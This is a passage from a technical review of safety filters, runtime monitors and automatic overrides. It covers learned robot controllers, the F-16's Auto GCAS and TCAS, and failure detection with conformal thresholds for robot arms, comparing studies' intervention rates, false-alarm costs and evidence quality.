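The best choice also depends on whether the filter stays on after training. With the filter on, agents with minimal-correction filters docked in 93% to 96% of two-dimensional attempts, compared with 73% to 92% for the simplex filters. In three dimensions, the explicit simplex filter with a penalty had the highest docking rate whether the filter was on or off.

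Hamilton and colleagues ran the study partly because they distrusted earlier comparisons. When they reran published studies from the original code and removed unfair differences, almost all the gains attributed to the safe-learning methods disappeared. In some studies, only the safe learner started from easier positions. In others, the researchers had tuned only the safe method's settings, or made the ordinary learner continue after a crash that no real machine could survive. Eysenbach and colleagues' cliff cheetah had a similar advantage over an ordinary learner stuck at the bottom of the cliff.

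This is a serious criticism, but Hamilton and colleagues do not name the studies, say how many they reran or report the corrected results. It is a good reason to check the baseline in any such comparison, though it does not show how much of the field's progress was real.

### If the filter stays on

Dependence on the filter is a problem if engineers plan to remove it or if it might fail. If the filter stays on, it matters more whether it limits what the machine can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that an ideal filter imposes no such limit.

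Their ideal filter keeps the machine within the largest region from which it can stay safe forever, and changes an action only if that action would take the machine out of the region. Any policy run through the filter is therefore safe, and a policy that was already safe behaves exactly as it would without the filter. This means the best policy with the filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy without it.

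The theorem covers the final policy, not how quickly the learner finds it. It also requires the largest possible safe region. A filter with a margin, like the one for the wet floor, keeps the learner in a smaller region, so the learner can find only the best policy within that region. That policy may be as good as the best one in the largest safe region, or it may never press the button.

Oh and colleagues tested safety filters on a simulated car in two tasks, with five training runs each. Their most reliable filter simulated the proposed action followed by a fallback policy and checked whether the car could stop. With this filter, the car had no violations during training, and its final reward matched or exceeded that of CPO and ordinary SAC. In the task that rewarded driving fast around a circle inside four walls, the filter also sped up learning, probably because it removed attempts that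 would have ended at a wall. A second filter, which relied on a learned value function, allowed some violations but fewer than either method without a filter. The first filter's guarantee depends on a stationary car being safe, which makes the check much easier than it would be for a robot balancing on one leg.

A filter can still reduce performance if the learner has never trained with it. The machine may then chatter, or move back and forth at a limit, as Wang and colleagues' robot did. When Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues added a filter to a small real drone's controller only after training, the drone followed its path poorly. A controller trained with the filter flew more smoothly and accurately.

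They also subtracted a penalty proportional to the square of each correction, which worked better than other penalties in their experiments. Doubling the size of a correction quadruples the penalty, so the learner earns more reward by moving towards safe actions even before it can avoid corrections entirely.

### When removing the filter makes results worse

In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) found a larger benefit from a filter than Hamilton and colleagues did. Their learner chooses a control action and how long to hold it before the next update. Longer intervals save computing and communication, but an unstable machine can fall over between updates. The filter predicts the machine's state at the next update and, if the tilt would be too large, substitutes a standard stabilising controller and the shortest interval.

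They chose the tilt limit based on how hard this backup can push. The pendulum's motor reaches its maximum force at a tilt of about 10.5 degrees, so the filter takes over at 8.6 degrees, when the backup can still push harder.

Haroon and colleagues trained three versions of each learner with the filter and three without. Removing the filter shortened the average interval on all three machines:

| Machine | With filter | Without filter |
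|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.385 s | 0.266 s |
| Pole balanced on a cart | 0.308 s | 0.167 s |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 0.281 s | 0.222 s |

Without the filter, the cart also strayed about twice as far from its target position, and the drone three times as far. On a more realistic drone with 12 state variables, the interval hardly changed, but the tilt error roughly doubled.

This experiment removed both the filter and the penalty for triggering it, so it cannot separate their effects. Given Hamilton and colleagues' results, the penalty may account for much of the difference. Another comparison suggests the override also helped. Haroon and colleagues trained a learner with an adjustable penalty for the same predicted violations, but no override. This learner's intervals were 21% to 52% shorter than those of the learner with the filter, and on the drone it exceeded the limit on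 35% of steps.

The two studies also measure different things. Hamilton and colleagues' evaluation favors agents that can work without the filter, while Haroon and colleagues leave it on. Their results also differ on the algorithm, since PPO failed to learn useful timing on Haroon and colleagues' pendulum. Neither study's ranking of methods is therefore likely to apply to every task.

### Who is in control when the filter fires often

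In the main version of Haroon and colleagues' method, the filter intervened on at most 2% of steps for the best policies on these three machines, so the learner was clearly in control. When they fixed the pendulum's interval at 0.40 seconds, close to the main version's average, and let the learner choose only the force, the filter intervened on 80.6% of steps. In similar tests, it intervened on 0.0% of steps for the cart and 0.8% for the drone.

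Every intervention on the pendulum cut the interval to 0.05 seconds, so the average interval was only 0.118 seconds. The backup chose about four actions for each one by the learner, but its actions were so short that they took up only about a third of the running time. In effect, the learner pushed the pendulum towards danger for 0.4 seconds, and the backup then needed several quick corrections to keep it upright.

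The safety record of a system whose backup can override the learner is mainly evidence about the backup and provides almost no evidence about the learned policy. The same is true of the system's performance, so the learner may be credited with results the backup produced. Any figure for how often the backup fires should also state what it is a share of, since the same behaviour here amounts to 81% of decisions but 34% of running time.

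A high intervention rate doesn't show whether the learner is dangerous or the filter is too strict. On the pendulum, the learner's fixed timing caused the interventions, because the same filter almost never fired when the learner could choose its own intervals. In Hamilton and colleagues' three-dimensional docking task, the implicit minimal-correction filter was too strict. It intervened on practically every step, and success was about 3%. Agents trained with only a penalty docked 80% of the time without this filter and 3% with it.

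That filter left the learner no influence over what the spacecraft did. With the filter on, the three training methods that used it ended with exactly the same average reward, attempt length and success rate, so no one could tell a good learner from a bad one by looking only at those results.

### Judging safety by whether a robot can recover

Most of these filters keep a machine inside a safe set by checking or changing the learned controller's actions at the boundary. Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) argue in *Recoverability, Not Invariance* that staying inside such a set is the wrong requirement for fast robots. These robots often perform best near the limits of tyre grip or motor power, where models are least accurate. If the fast behaviour itself must be provably safe, the robot has to either rely on a poor model or stay well away from those limits.

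They propose to certify only a trusted recovery behaviour. Engineers calculate a region around its planned path, which they call a tube, from which the recovery behaviour is certain to bring the robot back. The robot may do anything while it remains in the tube, and a monitor switches to recovery before it leaves. After the switch at time *τ*, the distance *L* from the planned path satisfies

*L*(*t*) ≤ *e*^(−*γ*(*t* − *τ*)) × *L*(*τ*),

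where *γ* is the speed of recovery. A tube of radius *r* can tolerate disturbances up to *γr*, because recovery then pulls the robot inwards at least as fast as the disturbance pushes it out.

The title exaggerates the break with earlier methods. The robot still has to stay inside a certified region, and the recovery behaviour has to keep it there after the switch. Berrueta and colleagues acknowledge that the approach shares its premise with simplex filters. In practice, it differs mainly because they schedule the switch in advance and do not alter the fast controller's commands before it.

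The method was tested in 20 simulated drone flights past an obstacle of uncertain size. The fast plan used an obstacle radius of 0.30 m, although the real obstacle extended 0.66 to 0.80 m from its centre along each axis. The recovery plan used the full 0.80 m. The method was compared with a filter that used the same two plans but blended their commands.

| Method | Safe arrivals | Time to goal | Path length | Clearance from obstacle |
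|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending filter | 20/20 | 6.72 s | 13.4 m | 0.23 m |
| Switch to recovery | 20/20 | 5.21 s | 12.3 m | 0.15 m |

The switch cut the flight time by 22.5%, but the drone passed closer to the obstacle. In 7 of the 20 flights, the drone reached the edge of the tube before the planned switch, and switching immediately still saved it. With a standard filter, the drone crashed in all 20 flights. That result is less informative because Berrueta and colleagues had this filter avoid only the 0.30 m obstacle, which was smaller than any real one.

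They also ran the monitor on a full-size autonomous racing car for 30 minutes in the rain, at up to 20 m/s. The car switched to recovery eight times, and its tracking error fell sharply each time. The test shows that the method can run in real time on a real vehicle, though with approximations instead of exact calculations. There was no comparison with another safety method, so the test is not evidence of a gain in speed.

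The proof covers only a single switch to recovery. The car must have returned to its aggressive driving between the eight recoveries, but Berrueta and colleagues list a certified way to return as future work. They also suggest that a robot could learn on real hardware while the recovery behaviour protects it, but neither test included this.

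## When an automatic system takes over from a fighter pilot

A safety filter can override a human or a learned controller. Since 2014, US Air Force F-16 fighters have carried the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes the controls when the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot has not pulled up. It is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft flies into the ground because its pilot is disoriented, distracted or unconscious.

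*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9 g, nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. A recorded voice told him to pull up, and his instructor shouted over the radio. The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Warnings were unlikely to help, because such a blackout incapacitates a pilot for about 28 seconds, according to research cited in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025).

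### From prediction to recovery

The software continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if a recovery began now. *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, a set of slides by Skoog, the project's manager at NASA, divides this path into three phases. The aircraft first continues on its course for a short delay, then rolls until its wings are level and pulls up at 5 g, and finally climbs in a straight line.

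The software compares this path with a digital terrain map. It scans an area ahead of the aircraft, groups the terrain points into distance bands and keeps the highest point in each. This simplification is cautious because it treats a peak to one side as if it lay straight ahead. If the predicted path comes too close to the resulting profile, the autopilot takes over (the abort) and flies the recovery climb (the fallback). It returns control once the aircraft will clear the terrain.

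The F-16 version has only this one recovery manoeuvre, which engineers could verify in advance. The manoeuvre also matches what pilots learn in training, and Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots view the system more favourably.

### Why preventing collisions came third

The designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Under the first requirement, the system must not injure the pilot or put the aircraft out of control. It also must not act during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when a supporting subsystem has failed. Under the second, it must not act during landings, and the pilot must be able to turn it off. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller safety buffers, which gives less protection.

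The designers deliberately accepted missed aborts in some of these rules. An aircraft that is too slow for the recovery, or whose navigation has failed, may crash without the system intervening. They preferred that to a takeover that might cause a crash.

Avoiding interference with the pilot ranks above preventing collisions because pilots may turn off a system that annoys them, and it then protects nobody. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues (1998), in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria*, wrote that pilots quickly learned to "tune out" the warnings of earlier systems or switched them off. Aviation engineers call an unneeded or premature intervention a nuisance activation. Hobbs and colleagues report that one pilot in a study of Auto GCAS said a single false activation would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

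Suppose a version that takes over early prevents 98% of crashes while it is on, and one that takes over later prevents 90%. The early version saves more pilots only if they leave it on more than about 92% as often as the later one. These percentages are invented, but they show how a stricter threshold can reduce safety if it leads pilots to switch the system off, even when the extra takeovers themselves do no harm.

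*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with 15 test pilots that support the designers' ranking. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it could avoid false alarms. The study does not show how many pilots would have switched off a stricter version, because it was qualitative and test pilots had far more experience of the system than ordinary squadron pilots.

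### A threshold measured in seconds

The designers measured how close the aircraft was to a crash by its "time available", which is how long the system could still delay the recovery before the aircraft would just scrape the ground. At zero, an immediate recovery barely succeeds, and a higher value means the system is acting earlier.

To find out when a recovery starts too early, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles. The pilots started a recovery when they reached their own comfort threshold, then rated its timing and their anxiety. Lyons and colleagues explain that the anxiety ratings helped to identify recoveries that pilots had started sooner or later than intended. The results led to the criterion that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds available.

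For example, an aircraft descending at 150 m/s over flat ground drops 225 m in 1.5 seconds, so a recovery that starts with 1.5 seconds available clears the ground by 225 m. The recovery also uses up height. If the aircraft's speed along its path is 200 m/s, a steady 5 g pull-up takes about 330 m, so it has to begin roughly 555 m above the ground, or higher if the aircraft must first roll upright.

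Earlier efforts had defined nuisances by height above the ground. Skoog argues that time is the better measure because it adjusts for speed and dive angle. A clearance of 225 m equals 1.5 seconds of flight at 150 m/s but 4.5 seconds at 50 m/s, and most pilots would find a takeover at 4.5 seconds far too early.

The system in service takes over later than the earliest point the criterion allows. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the system's designers chose a range of 0.25 to 0.8 seconds. In the same illustrative dive, the aircraft would clear the ground by about 38 to 120 m.

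The method works because an alert pilot would normally have pulled up before the last 1.5 seconds, so one who has not is probably unaware of the danger. Waiting therefore makes false aborts rarer, and it reduces protection only slightly as long as the recovery still works. The risk rises sharply as the time left approaches zero, because a small error then means a crash.

The engineers let pilots define what counted as a nuisance activation, then looked for a system that prevented crashes within that limit. They therefore did not have to estimate how much harm a nuisance activation does, which the cost rule would require. However, the pilots in the study knew they were diving at the ground and were ready to recover. A pilot flying low in combat may have a different comfort threshold, which is one reason to offer a second mode.

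A system set for fighters may also take over too late in ordinary light aircraft. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a report sponsored by the US aviation regulator, consider 4 to 10 seconds acceptable when a civilian pilot is unaware and disoriented. They base this on limited flight tests (53 flights totalling 61.3 hours). Civilian pilots also rarely need to fly as close to terrain as fighter pilots, so an earlier takeover interferes less with their work.

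### Saves without a denominator

The system has clearly saved lives. The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, a page from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, lists 12 saves and 13 pilots. The system has already met a forecast, cited by Altunkaya and Özkol, that it would save 11 F-16s and nine pilots over the fleet's remaining life.

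These totals do not come with the number of flight hours, nuisance activations in service or crashes that the system failed to prevent, so they cannot give a rate for either false or missed aborts. LeClair and colleagues, some of whom had tested Auto GCAS on the F-16 and F-35, write that some nuisance activations are expected in military flying, but they give no figure.

Calling an incident a save also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the first pilot the system saved was conscious and helped with the recovery. He pulled 7 g and levelled out 1,680 feet above the ground, about 1,300 feet higher than the automatic recovery would have. Nobody can know whether he would have reacted in time on his own. It is much clearer that the student needed the system, because he was unconscious.

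AFRL also states that controlled flight into terrain accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 fatalities. But Lyons and colleagues describe the 98% as a design figure based on historical accidents, so it is not a measured success rate.

Flight tests provide better evidence that the recovery works. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in over 141 flight hours. On the last flight, the aircraft flew low enough to kick up desert dust without a nuisance activation, but one good flight is weak evidence of how often rare nuisance activations occur. The test crews also deliberately provoked many of the recoveries, so the tests do not show how often recoveries would occur in normal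 flying.

The system took a long time to win acceptance. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of Air Force slides, dates the start of development to 1983 or earlier and describes fierce resistance from pilots. Skoog counts seven crashes and five deaths that the system could have prevented from the start of his later project to the time of his slides. Some of the delay was technical, but delaying a useful system leads to more missed aborts.

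### Leaving recovery to the last moment

Altunkaya and Özkol try to design a recovery that starts as late as possible and still works. They call a recovery nuisance-free if it is both timely and aggressive. It is timely if the lowest point of the aircraft's path just reaches a chosen buffer above the ground. It is aggressive if at least one control command, such as the pitch rate, reaches its permitted maximum before that point. A gentler recovery would have to start earlier, and the pilot might find it unnecessary.

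Most published designs predict the recovery path in flight, as the F-16's software does. Altunkaya and Özkol argue that this takes so much computing that engineers typically use a simplified aircraft model. Their own design uses a control barrier function, which restricts the commands the aircraft may follow based only on its current state. Let *b* be the aircraft's height above the buffer. If the controls act directly on vertical acceleration, the restriction has the form

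*b*″ + *k*₁*b*′ + *k*₀*b* ≥ 0,

where *b*′ is the rate of climb, *b*″ is the upward acceleration, and *k*₁ and *k*₀ are positive settings. High above the ground, *k*₀*b* is large and the pilot can dive freely. As the aircraft gets lower, that term shrinks, and in a fast descent *b*′ is strongly negative. The sum can then stay above zero only if the aircraft accelerates upwards.

The design adapts this restriction to the aircraft's pitch, bank and speed so that it takes effect at the right moment in each dive. A separate set of limits prevents the recovery from stalling or overloading the aircraft. In 850 simulated dives with random starting conditions, the F-16 avoided the ground 849 times without a nuisance activation. That is a good result, but a system that failed on average once in 200 dives would still do at least as well about 7% of the time.

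Late activation leaves little room for errors in the aircraft model. In the earlier illustration, a 5 g pull-up from a descent of 150 m/s used about 330 m of altitude. If the aircraft were heavier than the software assumed and managed only 4.5 g, it would need about 45 m more, or 0.3 seconds of descent. A system that acted with 0.25 seconds available would hit the ground, while one with 1.5 seconds available would still clear it by about 180 m.

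A prediction therefore has to account for the aircraft's weight, equipment and available thrust, and the autopilot's delay. Errors in the terrain map and navigation system reduce the same margin. A barrier function does not require predicting the whole path, but Altunkaya and Özkol optimise its adaptive settings in advance, so the settings still depend on an accurate model.

Skoog's plan for test flights over smooth terrain shows one way to approach such a limit safely. The team simulated every dive first and began with a margin of at least 4 seconds. For dives that recreated accidents, they then planned to reduce the margin to 3, 2 and finally 1.5 seconds, stopping earlier if the crew reached its comfort threshold.

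### Risk ratios and alert rates in mid-air collisions

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) on large airliners helps pilots avoid other aircraft but leaves the flying to them. It estimates how soon two aircraft will be closest and how far apart they will pass. If both values are below set thresholds, it can issue a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to descend at 1,500 feet per minute.

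TCAS has to act much earlier than Auto GCAS because a pilot has to respond to its advisories. It allows pilots five seconds to react, and LeClair and colleagues report that advisories come 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. In that time, either aircraft may still turn or level off for ordinary reasons, so some advisories are unneeded.

Designers measure the safety benefit with a risk ratio, the probability of a collision with the system divided by the probability without it. A ratio of 1 means the system has no effect, and a ratio above 1 means it makes flying more dangerous. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains that engineers usually count near mid-air collisions instead of actual collisions. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. Fewer than one in ten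 would be an actual collision.

In simulations, the collision-avoidance system TCAS reduced the risk of collision by an estimated factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it, and about 62 when both did and both crews followed its advice. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic controller's instruction that conflicted with its TCAS advisory.

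A system that alerted at every passing aircraft might achieve a low risk ratio, so designers also count alerts in encounters that were not dangerous. For ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, they assigned a large cost to a collision and smaller costs to issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. An optimisation program then found the action with the lowest expected cost in each situation. This extends the cost rule to a series of decisions, with waiting as one of the options.

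Waiting can be the best choice even when another aircraft is approaching at nearly the same height. Katz and colleagues explain that it may not yet be clear whether the other aircraft will pass above or below, and an early instruction could send the pilot the wrong way. The costs partly reflect the judgment of the developers, who spent 15 months adjusting and retesting the system to balance safety against unneeded alerts.

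LeClair and colleagues apply the risk ratio to ground collisions. They divide the crashes that occur with the system into those it was never designed to prevent, those it tried and failed to prevent, and those it caused. Suppose 100 aircraft would crash without the system, and the three groups contain 10, 6 and 4 crashes. The risk ratio is then 20/100, or 0.2. The system reduces the total from 100 crashes to 20, but four of those 20 involve people who would otherwise have been safe.

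LeClair and colleagues propose limits on automatic takeovers in light aircraft, with the strictest for takeovers that create a danger. They also distinguish nuisance activations, which come too early but for predictable reasons, from erroneous ones, which result from faults such as a wrong terrain map.

| Event | Proposed maximum rate |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation while cruising at least 1,000 feet above mountains | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
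| Nuisance activation while flying continuously at the minimum clearance over mountains | 1 in 10 flight hours |
| Failure to clear the terrain | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk near an airport | 1 in 10,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk while cruising | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |

They argue that the system's failure to prevent a crash is more tolerable than a crash it causes, because in the first case the aircraft was already in danger. The nuisance limit is looser for low flight because it is hard to tell normal flying from danger when the aircraft is close to mountains.

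### How unneeded alerts weaken protection

Katz and colleagues report that TCAS, whose thresholds dated from the 1990s, began to produce too many alerts as air traffic grew denser, especially near busy airports, where pilots may keep their distance by sight. Unneeded alerts can tire pilots and make them distrust the system, so the developers of ACAS X used records of TCAS alerts to reduce the number of unneeded ones.

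Ground-proximity warnings have a similar problem. FlightGlobal's *Nuisance warnings could deter quick response by pilots* describes a UK Civil Aviation Authority study that found seven times as many false and nuisance warnings as genuine hard warnings. In the flight-recorder data for April 2005 to March 2006, 12 of 54 hard warnings were genuine. A pilot who knows that most warnings are unneeded has a reason to check the instruments before pulling up, which leaves less time to escape when a warning is genuine.

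Evidence on whether pilots react late is mixed. Earlier research by the Flight Safety Foundation and the International Civil Aviation Organization found that they often delay. But in all 12 genuine cases in the UK flight-recorder data, the crews reacted well within the expected time. Twelve cases are too few to rule out an occasional dangerous delay, and they do not include pilots who had switched their warnings off. LeClair and colleagues report that operators of light aircraft often ignore or disable systems that produce many nuisance warnings.

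Auto GCAS avoids part of this problem because, as long as it is switched on, it works whether or not the pilot believes a warning. Two arrows on the pilot's display also move toward each other as a takeover approaches, and test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the arrows helped them anticipate it.

Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might take more risks, using the display's arrows to fly closer to the ground or treating the automatic recovery as a combat tool. The designers assumed that pilots would fly as they had before, and the number of saves cannot show whether that is true.

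## When robot arms and humanoids stop or ask for help

Auto GCAS can calculate when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, because its designers know how the aircraft moves and have a map of the terrain. Nobody has a similar formula for when a robot arm will drop a cup. Many arms now run on learned policies that turn camera images into movements. The most general of these policies, called vision-language-action models, also follow written instructions. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on detecting their failures, puts their success rate at 80–90% on familiar tasks and 30–60% on new ones. Engineers therefore add a monitor that scores how abnormal the robot's situation is. When the score passes a threshold, the robot stops or asks a person for help.

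### Setting a threshold from successful runs

The score has no natural units, so a designer cannot tell in advance whether 4 is a high value. Conformal prediction, a statistical method, turns a chosen false-alarm rate into a threshold. It needs recordings of successful runs only, which is useful because failures are expensive to collect and too varied to list. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, used it as follows:

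1. Choose *α*, the share of successful runs that may set off a false alarm.
2. Record *N* successful runs and note the highest score in each.
3. Sort these peaks from lowest to highest.
4. Use the peak in position (*N* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, as the threshold.
5. Raise an alarm in any later run whose score exceeds it.

Suppose nine successful runs have peaks of 2.1, 2.4, 2.6, 2.9, 3.0, 3.3, 3.7, 4.2 and 5.8, and *α* is 20%. Since 10 × 0.8 = 8, the threshold is the eighth-lowest peak, 4.2. A tenth successful run is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, and it exceeds 4.2 only if it takes one of the top two, so the chance of a false alarm is 20%. With nine runs, the false-alarm rate cannot be set below 10%. A rate of 5% needs at least 19 runs, and with exactly 19 the threshold is the highest peak.

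The guarantee holds only if the new run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones. It is also an average over all the sets of runs an engineer might have recorded. If the 19 runs include no unusual ones, the threshold will be too strict. The chance that none of the 19 runs scores in the top tenth is 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%, so about one set in seven gives an actual false-alarm rate above 10%.

Conformal prediction limits the rate of false aborts but doesn't guarantee a limit on missed ones. It also doesn't account for how common failures are or how much harm they do, so a designer who picks a 5% false-abort rate out of habit has not applied the cost rule.

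### Detection on a surgical robot

Huang and colleagues tested their monitor on four tasks, two in simulation and two on the da Vinci Research Kit, the surgical robot from the Recovery RL experiments. The monitor had learned from successful demonstrations how the camera image should change after each command, and it scored how far the actual change departed from this. The researchers set *α* to 5% and used 19 calibration runs per task.

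With a camera on the robot's wrist, the monitor detected 306 of 320 failures (95.6%) and raised false alarms in 2 of 80 successful runs (2.5%). With so few successful runs, the true false-alarm rate could be from about 1% to 9%. On average, the alarm came 0.98 seconds after the failure began. It took 0.07 seconds when simulated blood covered the camera during a needle pickup, and 3.44 seconds when the needle started in an unusual position. These delays exclude the 14 failures the monitor missed.

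With a fixed camera overlooking the workspace, the same method detected only 46.2% of failures, with no false alarms. The rule for setting the threshold was the same, so the difference came from how well each camera's scores separated failures from successes. The wrist monitor caught 98.7% of the 230 failures that Huang and colleagues caused deliberately, but 87.8% of the 90 that arose naturally. The lower figure is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

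In *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) let the threshold vary during the task, because some moments in a successful run normally score higher than others. When Huang and colleagues tried a varying threshold, false alarms fell from two to none, but detection also fell, to 87.5%.

A monitor can also be late because it computes slowly. Xu and colleagues compared theirs with STAC, an earlier monitor that samples 256 possible action plans at every step and checks whether they agree with the previous ones. STAC took 1.45 seconds per step, while their best-performing score took about 0.04. In nearly all their simulated tests, STAC raised its alarms after a successful run would have ended.

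*VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the repeated sampling. Its monitor raises an alarm if successive plans disagree or if the policy's internal signals differ too much from those in training. In tests on six real-world tasks, neither trigger worked well on every task, but the combination worked well on nearly all of them. However, if each trigger has a 5% false alarm rate, the combined rate can reach 10%.

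### When conditions differ from the calibration runs

Xu and colleagues also tested real robots in altered conditions. One robot had to fold a towel that started crumpled beside an unfamiliar blue spatula, and another had to clean up a spill with a green towel after training with white and grey ones. When the threshold came from runs in normal conditions, most of the monitors they compared performed worse, and some flagged nearly every run, including the successful ones. The robots still sometimes succeeded, but their movements were often slow or jerky and scored badly.

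Thresholds calibrated on successful runs in the new conditions worked better. But to record those runs, someone has to let the robot try without a reliable monitor, and the robot has to succeed often enough to provide the data.

*SAFE* tested a monitor on tasks that were not used in its training or calibration. False alarms stayed close to the chosen rate on two of five benchmarks and exceeded it on the other three. On a real arm, the monitor barely separated successes from failures on new tasks, scoring at most 64 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

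One remedy is to create varied conditions in advance. Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, added distracting objects and reworded instructions to the runs used for training and calibration. This improved detection in simulation and on a real arm, as measured by F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The result was still poor for one of the two real-robot policies. Its F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but flagging every run as a failure would have scored 0.73. F1 does not count successful runs that are correctly left alone, so it can favour a monitor that is far too strict when most runs fail.

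Another remedy is to check each anomaly before acting on it. *Failure Identification in Imitation Learning Via Statistical and Semantic Filtering* (2026) uses a model that interprets images to discard anomalies caused by harmless changes in the scene. This filter can remove false alarms, but it may also discard a real failure, and it cannot catch failures that the first check missed.

### Whether an alarm is worth acting on

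An accurate alarm may still come too late, or trigger a response that loses more than it saves. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, measured this in simulation by saving the complete state of the robot and its surroundings at thousands of moments, then replaying what followed if the robot continued or tried a scripted recovery. They used the recorded runs to calculate what would be lost with a third response, stopping and resetting the scene.

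For stopping and resetting, the highest false-alarm rate worth accepting is

*f** = (*p*/(1 − *p*)) × (saving per failure)/(cost per false alarm),

where *p* is the share of attempts that fail. In one set of tests, *p* was 13.7%. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful attempt at 0.1. Their simplest monitor raised an alarm when the arm had made no progress for some time. It caught 87.9% of failures, but only at step 133 of 220 on average, so it saved about 0.08 per failure. A false alarm cost about 1.24, because it required a reset and a new attempt that might fail. The break-even rate is therefore 0.159 × 0.08/1.24, or about 1%.

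They had tuned the monitor for 5% false alarms on other recorded runs. The table shows its results on new runs with two robot policies.

| Policy | Failures detected | Average time of alarm | False alarms | Break-even rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 87.9% | step 133 of 220 | 7.25% | 1.01% |
| π0.5 | 51.9% | step 129 of 220 | 7.04% | 0.45% |

With the first policy, acting on the alarms required 0.08 more resets per completed task than never intervening. Even a detector that caught every failure at the first step would have helped only if its false-alarm rate stayed within 2.0–3.3%, so the usual target of 5% was already too high. A monitor modelled on *SAFE* ranked failures well, but its false-alarm rate reached 26.5% with the same 5% target. None of the monitors clearly reduced resets in the main tests. When 34% of attempts failed, the *SAFE*-style monitor reduced them slightly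 because more of its alarms were justified.

Using a scripted recovery instead of a reset cut the added penalty of acting on alarms by a factor of 3 to 13. The script released the object if necessary, backed the arm away and let the policy try again. In 14 of the first policy's 66 failures, continuing had an estimated success rate of at least 50% at some point. Counting the script as an option too raised that number to 34. With a deliberately weakened policy, however, the script offered fewer chances of success than continuing.

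Every failure in these tests was an attempt that ran out of time, with no damage or injury, so a missed abort wasted only part of an attempt. If each failure had also done damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm had come early enough to prevent it, the break-even rate for the first policy would have risen from 1% to about 11%, and the same monitor would have been worth using. The study is therefore good evidence against stopping a robot to save time, but weak evidence against stopping it to prevent injury.

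### Asking a person instead of stopping

Some failures begin with an ambiguous instruction. Suppose a person tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. If the robot guesses, it may damage the microwave. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, which uses conformal prediction to decide when a robot should ask for help.

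A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model gives each option a probability. To calibrate the system, researchers collect about 400 situations with known correct answers and find a cut-off that the correct answer passes in the required share of them. When deployed, the robot keeps every option above this cut-off. If only one remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose.

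Suppose the cut-off is 0.2, and the model gives the plastic bowl 0.75 and the metal bowl 0.15. The robot picks up the plastic bowl, because only that option is above the cut-off. A higher target for success might lower the cut-off to 0.1, and then the robot would ask which bowl to pick up. A lower cut-off is stricter here because it keeps more options in consideration.

For tasks with several steps, calibration uses the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step. One difficult step can therefore lower the cut-off for the whole task and make the robot ask for help at easy steps too.

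Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on an arm that sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target | Correct plan | Task completed | Robot asked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, no questions | none | 41% | 38% | 0% of trials |
| Toy food, KnowNo | 75% | 76% | 74% | 92% of trials (58% of steps) |
| Kitchen, no questions | none | 62% | 51% | 0% of trials |
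| Kitchen, KnowNo | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |

The tasks differ too much for the table to isolate the effect of the target. When Ren and colleagues raised the target from 75% to 99% on the same simulated tasks, the robot succeeded more often and asked more questions. The guarantee covers the choice of plan but not its execution, which is why the kitchen robot completed a smaller share of tasks than its target.

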